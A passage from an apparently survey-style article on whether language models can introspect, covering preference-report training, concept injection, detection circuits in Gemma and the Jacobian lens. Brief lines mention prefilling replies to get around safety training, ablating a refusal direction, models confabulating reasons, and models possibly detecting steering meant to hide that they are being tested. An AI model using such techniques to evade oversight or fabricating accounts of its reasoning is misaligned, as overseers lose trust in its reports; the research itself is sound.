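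The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate how much weight they gave each attribute. These estimates correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily they weighted each attribute.

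The weights the two models reported correlated with the weights they used in their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation, so the reports contained large errors. Before the training on choices, however, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense would have been little help in guessing the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

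Training the models on accurate reports of the weights for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite from earlier research on people is about 0.80. Part of the gain may have come from the models learning what the answers tend to look like, including that a character may strongly dislike something most people want.

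The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This is useful for getting better explanations, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could explain the improvement here. For example, a model's general idea of what Jean Valjean would want from a breakfast cereal could guide both its choices and its reports.

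### A preference vector and a report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, moved the experiment to open models, where they could look for the cause of an accurate report. Each character has a preference vector p of five weights, and the value of an option x is

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

The fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, so that miles and decibels can be added together. In this invented example, Prometheus is choosing a hotel:

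| | Distance from centre | Room size | Guest rating | Noise | Age of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | 60 | −20 | 10 | 100 | −40 |
| Hotel A, rescaled | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Hotel B, rescaled | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weights inferred from the model's choices | 50 | −10 | −20 | 100 | −60 |
| Report early in training | −60 | 40 | 100 | −80 | −40 |
| Report later in training | 40 | 30 | 50 | 80 | −50 |

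Hotel A scores 41 and Hotel B scores 99, so the model learns to pick B, even though most travellers would prefer the quieter, more central and better-rated A. If p̂ stands for the weights inferred from the model's choices and p̃ for the weights it reports, the two measures are

$$\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat p, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat p, \tilde p)$$

Faithfulness here means only that the reports match the choices, whatever the reason. Atkinson and colleagues reserve "introspection" for reports that are also grounded. In the example, decision performance is 0.97. The early report is what a sensible traveller might write, but its faithfulness is −0.55. The later report reaches 0.81 although it has the wrong sign for both room size and guest rating. A report can therefore score around 0.8 and still contain serious mistakes.

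The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters. At checkpoint 1,000, its decision performance was 0.82, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, without any training on self-reports. The delay resembles grokking, except that the late improvement came on a different task from the one in training.

Smaller models learned to choose according to their trained preferences but not to report those preferences accurately. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, decision performance always ended near 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest model gave reports that were moderately faithful to their choices, presumably because common sense guided both. Training on random preferences destroyed this agreement, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter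 models ended with negative faithfulness, which nobody has explained. In the Gemma 4 family, too, only the larger of two models combined good choices with faithful reports, but its reports did not lag behind its choices.

When Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before answering, however, its reports were comparatively faithful throughout training, with no early collapse. This result comes from a single training run. A model that can write first might imagine several choices and infer the weights from them, in which case it would again be learning about itself from text.

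### Where the model stores a preference

Atkinson and colleagues think the reports improve when the preferences move to earlier layers. They removed the adapter from one layer after another and noted when the learned preferences disappeared from the model's choices and reports. This happened five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one. They hypothesise that the network already has ways of putting a preference into words, but that these work only if the preference is available early enough. For the same kind of reason, a small transformer failed to combine two facts when it had stored the second one in the wrong layers.

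To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B with adapters on different sets of its 40 layers. The model could not report its preferences when all 40 layers had adapters, but its reports were much more faithful when only the first 10, 15 or 20 did. Training only the later layers left faithfulness at about zero or below, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer weights to train.

If a choice and a report draw on the same stored preference, they should depend on the same parts of the adapter. The researchers tested this with 32 pairs of small adapters. The two adapters in each pair learned one new character's choices from the same data, one on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well and faithfulness was below 0.3 for the early model and above 0.9 for the late one.

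For each model, they turned the small adapter up gradually from zero and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's predictions. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then compared the two lists of contributions:

$$\text{attribution similarity} = \frac{a_{\text{choice}} \cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{choice}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{report}}\rVert}$$

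This measure is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups of models. For choices, layer 38 mattered most in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

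These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their full effect.

This is better evidence of grounding than an accurate report alone, because it connects the report to the stored preference that drives the choices. But every faithful model was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so the checkpoints themselves may explain some of the difference. Within the early checkpoint, similarity and faithfulness correlated across the 100 characters at only about 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't yet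 establish whether a particular model's report is grounded. Some accurate reports had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the models that gave them may be "correct confabulators", which reach the right answer by an unrelated route.

### Labels computed from activations

A preference that a model learns in training is a lasting property. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tried to test access to something more fleeting, the activations that a particular sentence produces. Theirs is the experiment in which models label sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The label is

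$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar h > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where h̄ is the average of the activations over the sentence's tokens at one layer, w is a direction the researchers choose, and c is a threshold. Nobody tells the model what w is, so it has to learn the labels from examples.

The researchers set w to either the direction that best separates morally acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones or a principal component of the activations. Principal components are directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. Accuracy rose as the models saw more examples. It was highest for the moral direction, lower for the first few principal components, and lower still for components that account for little of the variation. Accuracy was also well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues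 conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations.

The same pattern would appear if the models inferred the labels from the words. If the baby sentence has one label and a version with "hated" has the other, a model could infer that the labels are about morality without monitoring its activations. Directions with an obvious meaning would then be the easiest to learn.

The controls that Singh and colleagues ran support this explanation. They made the arbitrary direction by shuffling the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels before computing w. The models could hardly learn this direction, even though it still determines a label from the activations and a model with unrestricted access to them could have learned it. The classifier that used only the input embeddings matched the models at predicting labels from principal components, and it had seen no more examples than they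 had. Singh and colleagues note that the original results are therefore no longer evidence of privileged access, but that a better version of the test is still possible.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to strengthen this kind of test with an intervention. Its labels measured how strongly a model's knowledge competes with a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The researchers computed them by inserting the model's activations into an unrelated prompt and checking whether the continuation mentioned Paris or Rome. Adding a vector for the false answer made the model predict a stronger influence for that answer and a weaker one for the true answer. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the model monitors its beliefs.

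But Singh and colleagues later found that a classifier could predict these labels from the names alone. If the model also predicts them from the names, adding a vector for Rome disturbs the information it uses, and its prediction changes without the model monitoring its own state. So the intervention shows that the model's internal state affects the report, but not that the model is reporting on that state.

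A stricter test has to remove the clue from the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* did this to test a related question, whether models can control their activations. It had models repeat one fixed sentence for a score and found only small and inconsistent effects.

### A present state or stored knowledge

A model that reports a weight of 100 for noise could be monitoring how it compares two hotels at that moment. It could also be retrieving something like a stored fact, that Prometheus likes noisy hotels. People often do the latter, and can say that they hate noise without watching themselves choose a hotel.

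Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether their models introspect, and that training on the choices may also have taught the models to report the matching weights. Singh and colleagues call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but point out that the models' reports concern stable traits rather than the computation behind any single answer.

The stored-knowledge explanation seems more likely. The prompt for a report does include two options to compare, so the model may compute a choice without writing it, but no experiment has shown that the report depends on that computation. The shared parts in the faithful adapters are equally consistent with stored knowledge, since a single stored preference could feed both the choice and the report. The stored knowledge may also be about a character rather than the model. The training examples present the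 choices as those of Prometheus or Macbeth, and a model could learn a character's tastes from them much as it learns about characters from novels.

Privileged access is also doubtful. Singh and colleagues observe that an outsider can estimate the weights from the model's choices, which is how the researchers obtained them. Atkinson and colleagues needed only 16 one-token choices per character to do this, whereas they averaged 24 reports. Song and colleagues require a self-report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could learn with the same amount of computation, and by that standard these reports have no clear advantage.

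A more informative experiment would change a preference for one choice only. Researchers could use a steering vector to make noise matter less while the model compares two hotels, remove the vector once it has chosen, and then ask how much weight it gave noise in that choice. The model could not infer much from its own text, because an answer of "A" or "B" reveals very little about five weights. If it reported its usual weight of 100, it would probably be retrieving stored knowledge. A lower number would suggest that the report depends on what happened during that choice.

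## Detecting a concept injected into the activations

Researchers have already run a simpler experiment of this kind, called concept injection, in which the vector represents a concept such as bread rather than a change in preference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced the method with tests on nine Claude models.

### From vector to score

To build the vector for bread, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the same recording for other words, which removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

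$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}$$

To inject the concept, he added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream h at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The number α is the strength of the injection, which starts just before the question and continues while the model writes its answer.

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Another language model grades the answer. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to notice something before naming the concept, because a model that had already named the concept could have inferred the injection from its own text.

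Later studies score detection and identification separately. The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model reports an injected thought, and the false positive rate is the share of trials without an injection in which it does the same. A high detection rate is meaningful only if the false positive rate is low, since a model that always says "yes" would have a detection rate of 100%.

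Identification means naming the right concept. Detection is the more interesting result, because injecting the bread vector makes the word "bread" more probable whatever the question is.

### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 each detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. With that number of trials, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is far below 20%.

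Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It seldom detected random vectors, even much larger ones, reporting a thought in only 9 of 100 trials, so it wasn't simply reacting to the size of the disturbance. However, at a suitable strength, it detected the negative of a concept vector about as often as the vector itself, even though the negative has no obvious meaning. The words it named in those trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern.

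The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

Models also add details that nobody can check. When a vector for text in capital letters was injected, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, which is a good description, but added that the thought stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that such details may be made up, and that models still usually fail to detect injected concepts.

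### Thoughts, text and intentions

Lindsey tested whether the vector just makes a model behave as if the word "bread" were in the prompt. He injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did both well above chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best, so the injected concept did not simply replace the text. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, because some attention heads could retrieve the wording while others retrieve the more abstract representations in later layers.

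Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Developers can prefill a model's reply, meaning they write the beginning of it themselves. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

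He then repeated the conversation, but injected the bread vector into the activations before the prefilled word. The model tended to accept "bread" as its own choice, and even invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word did not have this effect. The model seems to compare the word with what its earlier activations had prepared it to produce. The injection made the model's report false, which shows that the report depended on the activations.

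The ability to detect prefilled replies has an obvious use, because people prefill replies to get around a model's safety training. Models never encounter injected concepts in training, so the mechanism that detects them presumably developed for another purpose. It may not be the mechanism that detects prefills, though. In Opus 4.1, prefill detection was most sensitive to injections just over halfway through the model, and injecting at the layer that worked best for detecting injected concepts had no effect on it.

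Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models could control their internal states rather than report them. He asked models to write a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the aquarium vector. The match was weaker when he told them not to think about aquariums, but it was still above the level for other words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as asking. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the sentence. Lindsey says this kind of control may not require introspection. An attention head that carries the word "aquariums" forward from the instruction could explain much of it.

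### Detection without identification

Anthropic's models are not open to outside researchers, so replications use open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald injected each of 821 concepts into two very large models at many layers and strengths. The rates below cover only coherent answers.

| Model | Detection, worst to best layer | Correct identification, worst to best layer | False positives |
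|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

There were few control trials, so the actual false positive rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. Detection rates at the best layers are still well above these figures.

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen gives "apple" when asked to name a word, so it may default to a typical noun when it lacks better information. Excluding "apple", its wrong guesses were still more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

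Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Three more experiments support this:

- The researchers made the model say the concept word in its previous turn, instead of "Ok". This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4. It caused no false positives when there was no injection.
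- They stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
- They measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, whereas correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The vector apparently needed time to push Qwen away from "apple".

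They draw a comparison with a 1977 paper in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. On this view, a model does notice something, but then invents an account of what it noticed.

But detection depends on which concept the researchers inject. In a later study, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments". These models could be more sensitive to some concepts than others without identifying which concept was injected.

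### How much is a bias towards "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias towards "yes", but much more when the questions resembled the original prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself.

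They therefore concentrated on layers and strengths where Qwen said "yes" much more often about itself. Even at one of these settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported its own injected thoughts at such layers. Some of the effect therefore remains after allowing for the bias, but a raw detection rate clearly overstates it.

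*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on experiments with 14 open models, explains the bias differently. It argues that injection makes a model less certain, shrinking the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no". If d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and no other answers are possible, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose d is −12 for "Is the Earth flat?" and −4 for "Do you detect an injected thought?", and an injection halves both values. The chance of "yes" rises from under 0.001% to 0.25% for the first question, and from 1.8% to 12% for the second. A researcher who counts "yes" answers would see an effect only on the question about injected thoughts, although the injection halved d for both.

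In the post's experiments, injection did tend to reduce large gaps in either direction. On average, it moved the score for the detection question no further towards "yes" than the scores for questions with an obvious "no" answer. But the detection score moved much further than the others in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and much less far in one with 32 billion.

The post also describes injecting one concept and asking about another, such as injecting "masquerades" and asking whether the model detected a thought about oceans. No model was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when the question named the injected concept. This weakens the claim that the models can identify the content of an injected thought, but the result would be expected if they detect only that something is wrong.

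Other results are harder to explain by a loss of certainty. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the later study of Gemma, describes two tests of Mistral 22B by Victor Godet. In one, injection shifted the scores towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. But in the other, which didn't require a "yes" or "no" answer, the model detected injections better than chance.

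### Signals that don't reach the answer

Injecting a vector while the model answers also makes it hard to tell whether the model recognises the concept or is only being pushed towards certain words. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by injecting the concept only during the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed, and removing the vector before asking the model about the injection. The model could then detect the injection only through its effects on the earlier activations, which were still available through attention.

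The injection raised the probability that their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, would output "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It explained how a transformer can access its earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document in the prompt, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token would be most probable if the network ended there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48, came close to 100% around layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that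 of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection.

An answer of "no" is therefore weak evidence that the network contains no trace of the injection. A later layer may combine the signal with stronger evidence for "no", as networks do with conflicting evidence on any subject, so finding a trace after a "no" doesn't establish that the answer was deliberate concealment.

To test whether the trace includes the concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and had it answer with a number, so a tendency to say "truth" would not directly help it choose "7". Near the end of the network, the predicted number carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. Accuracy was very uneven, at 99.9% for programming and 0% for both cats and bread.

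This appears to contradict the finding that models can't tell what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the activations may retain a concept without the model recognising it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel's team accept that their test can't rule this out. The team found the most information about the concept with a prompt for which detection was no better than chance. Their result therefore shows that the content is available to the network when it chooses from a list, but not that detection uses it.

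The wording of the prompt affected the results in ways that are hard to interpret. Asking whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than describing the injection, and it worked best when the researchers added meaningless filler text. But a model could answer that question from the concept itself, without noticing anything unusual. Falsely telling the model that the researchers had retrained it towards a concept worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

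These results also give some support to the explanation based on uncertainty. Injection hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this was larger than the effect on the question about the injection. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect of the concept vectors.

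### Carriers and gates

The best evidence against a simple bias comes from tracing the circuit behind the answer. Macar, Yang and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), using 500 concepts. Lindsey is a co-author, so this isn't a fully independent check on his results, but the model is open, so others can examine it.

The researchers first asked whether some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". If so, a detector could measure how far a vector v points along a fixed direction w and report an injection when w·v exceeds some positive threshold. Such a detector could never respond to both v and −v, since w·(−v) = −w·v. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs, so a single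 direction can't be the whole mechanism, though it does explain much of the variation between concepts.

The circuit Macar and colleagues found has two stages. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features, which they call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds most strongly to disturbances in a particular direction. Some are related to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to things like interjections in informal text.

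The carriers suppress a smaller group of features in later layers, which the researchers call gates. The gates promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. If enough carriers are active, the gates weaken and the model can answer "yes".

A toy version with two carriers shows why the circuit can respond to opposite disturbances. Let x be the size of a disturbance along some direction, positive or negative. One carrier responds to positive values and the other to negative ones, and both reduce a gate whose normal activity is b:

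$$\text{gate} = \max\bigl(0,\; b - \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)\bigr) = \max(0,\; b - |x|)$$

With b = 10, the gate's activity is 10 when x = 0 and 4 when x is 6 or −6. The activity of the most important gate in Gemma also peaks at zero and is lower on both sides.

Interventions support this account. Resetting the leading gates to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into runs without an injection led Gemma to report an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. Removing the features that most directly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

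Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on identification, lowering accuracy from 57.7% to 46.2%. To test this, the researchers began Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, and left it to name the concept. So detection and identification mostly rely on different parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald's experiments suggest.

Many of the gates also respond to text in or just before negative answers to questions, which suggests that they contribute to a general tendency to say "no". This partly supports the idea that injection weakens a confident "no". But injection does so through a particular set of features that respond to many different concepts, not just by blurring the model's output.

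### What post-training adds

Base models report injected thoughts too often when there are none for their answers to be informative. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% without one. Lindsey had also found that base versions of Claude did no better than chance. Macar and colleagues describe the circuit as absent from base models, although the main gate shows a much weaker form of the same pattern in them.

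To find out when the ability appears, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages of its training. After instruction tuning, the model still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. It first succeeded after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

The researchers then trained their own versions to see which part of this mattered:

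| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, further trained on preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Instruction-tuned model, DPO | +14.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model, DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model, DPO without instruction tuning | +8.4 |

The comparison between replies therefore seems to matter more than the content of the good replies. The subject of the replies mattered little, since training on any one of the available kinds of data gave the model at least some ability to detect injections. Macar and colleagues could not explain why the comparison matters, but part of the answer may be that DPO greatly reduces false positives. A model's report of an injection is informative only if the model reliably reports none when nothing has been injected.

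Post-training also seems to suppress the ability. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this training may also teach them to deny having thoughts. Researchers can often disable refusal by removing a single direction from a model's activations. In Gemma, at a fairly low injection strength, removing this direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. The gates remained after the change, so refusal and the gates affect the answer separately.

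The large increase in detection is unlikely to come only from a greater tendency to answer "yes", since false positives rose much less. Still, this version of Gemma answers "yes" one time in fourteen when nothing has been injected. If injections were rare, say one conversation in a hundred, about 92% of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

Macar and colleagues improved detection by training a single vector, always present in the network, on correct answers about 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false positives. They also cite Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who trained a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections. These results show that the information needed for detection is available inside the network, but they are weaker evidence of what a model does without the training. The training could also teach a model to recognise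 the typical effects of a steering vector.

### Injected thoughts and planted obsessions

In Lindsey's design, the model's activations are unusual in exactly the trials where someone has altered them. A model that detects only that its state is unusual would therefore give the same answers as one that detects interference. To distinguish these two possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they prompted the model with "You are obsessed with X" and told it that everything it wanted to say related to X. These prompts push the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations.

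Lindsey's main result held in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which detected a fair number of injected concepts with few false positives. But when the models had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, they often classed the planted obsession as an injected thought.

This alone isn't a serious mistake, because the choices didn't include interference through the prompt. The researchers therefore ran a version that included it. Neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

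It is unclear how widely this result holds. The paper mentions four models in its introduction, five in its methods and three in its discussion, and says that two of those three replicate Lindsey's findings. A third, Gemma 3 27B, largely reproduced the original effect but failed the three-choice version. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention, so its failure is weak evidence for or against the objection. Pearson-Vogel's team found that the same model detected injections quite well once they added a document to the prompt, even one about gardening. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

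Lindsey's experiment with injected words and sentences does not answer the objection. The Claude models could repeat the sentence and separately name the injected word, but they did not have to say whether a persistent thought came from the text or from interference with their activations, which is what Singh and colleagues asked.

### Does detecting an anomaly count?

One argument for calling this introspection is that the anomaly is not in the text. An injection trial and a control trial can have identical prompts, so a difference in the first word of the answer must come from the altered activations. Introspection also doesn't require the model to identify where the anomaly came from. Someone who suddenly feels anxious can report it correctly without knowing whether the cause is bad news or too much coffee. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might identify the content of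 its states but not their source. So failing their test doesn't show that a model can't introspect.

The best reply is that passing Lindsey's test doesn't show that a model can introspect. A word that doesn't fit its sentence also produces unusual activations and changes the model's next prediction, and nobody calls that introspection. If the same general reaction to irregularities leads a model to say "yes" in Lindsey's test, the model may have represented the situation as odd without representing its own state as odd. Singh and colleagues add that even passing their own test would not prove that a model had a second-order representation.

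In the Gemma circuit, many different carriers suppress the same gates, so the network has something close to a coarse-grained representation of "something is out of the ordinary", which is more than a direct push from "bread" to "yes". But some of the carriers also respond to ordinary text about rocks, and many of the gates respond to ordinary denials, so nothing yet shows that the circuit represents the network's own states. If a planted obsession suppressed the gates in the same way as an injection, Singh's explanation would become much more likely.

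In the models and settings where detection clearly exceeds the controls, it counts as introspection under a definition that requires privileged access. The model's report is accurate, it depends on the altered activations, and someone who saw only the prompt could not match it. This is a very limited form of introspection, though, because the model can often correctly report only that something is unusual. The evidence is insufficient to call detection introspection under a definition that also requires a second-order representation.

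For some purposes, the definition doesn't matter. Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and one proposed remedy is to steer their activations so that they don't recognise it. This could fail if a model can detect the steering, even if it is only reacting to irregularities in general.

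## Which internal states a model can report and reason with

Models can detect an injected thought without being able to name it, and can misdescribe how they add two numbers. They therefore seem unable to report some of their internal states. Using an idea from a theory about people, researchers at Anthropic have tried to find the states that a model can put into words and to test whether it also reasons with them.

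According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as recognising faces and keeping the body upright, and people are unaware of most of them. Some information enters a shared store, the workspace, where all the other processes can use it. Someone who notices a smell of burning can mention it, keep it in mind while walking to the kitchen, and work out whether they left the oven on. The workspace can hold very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

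### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model produces from that point on. For each layer ℓ, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

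Here h with the subscript ℓ, t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the other h is the residual stream at the end of the network, at position t or later. The derivative is a grid of numbers, called a Jacobian, that gives the effect of each entry of the first vector on each entry of the second. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over positions in 1,000 samples of text.

The averaging is meant to separate what a state represents from how the model uses it in any particular sentence. A representation of spiders might promote "eight" in a question about legs and "web" in a story about an old house, but over a thousand texts, the word it promotes most consistently should be "spider".

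To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this average and apply the network's usual final step, W:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\bigr)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The logit lens leaves out J, which is equivalent to assuming that every layer uses the same directions for the same words. Its output in earlier layers is mostly noise.

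The method also yields one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Sums of enough of these vectors could produce any activation, so the researchers allow only a few at a time. The J-space consists of all vectors of the form

$$c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_k v_k, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

where each v is the vector for one token and k is usually at most 25, about the number that are active at once. Every activation then has a J-space part, which is the closest vector of this form, and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would account for. It had meaningful contents from about a third of the way through the network until the last few layers, where it switched to the next token.

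### Report and control

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five properties of a human workspace. The model should be able to report the J-space's contents, change them when instructed, reason with them, use them for many different tasks, and do routine processing without them.

To test whether the model could report its internal states, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model gave it as its answer. The researchers then reran the model, swapping only the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in its activations, and it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most probable answers 88% of the time.

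This is partly expected, since the "Rugby" vector is defined as one that promotes the word "Rugby". The researchers therefore also built concept vectors as Lindsey did for concept injection, and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part had only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it was far more effective than swapping the remainder at the same strength.

They also injected a concept while the model read a question about injected thoughts, and wrote the start of its answer for it, saying that it had detected one. The model named the right concept in most trials, without having written the word earlier in its answer. This tests only whether the model can identify the concept, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection. Without an injection, the model's default guess was "elephant", much as Qwen's was "apple".

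To test control, researchers had the model copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

However, in these two kinds of task, just mentioning the concept or the sum put it in the J-space nearly as often as asking the model to concentrate on it. Forbidding the model to think about it also made little difference. Telling the model that the concept or sum was irrelevant reduced how often it appeared, which is better evidence of control than the citrus fruit example.

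Instructions also seem to affect the J-space more than the rest of the activations. When the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded. In four such tests, real examples moved the probes by three to six standard deviations, while instructions to imagine moved them by at most about one.

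### Reasoning with words the model doesn't write

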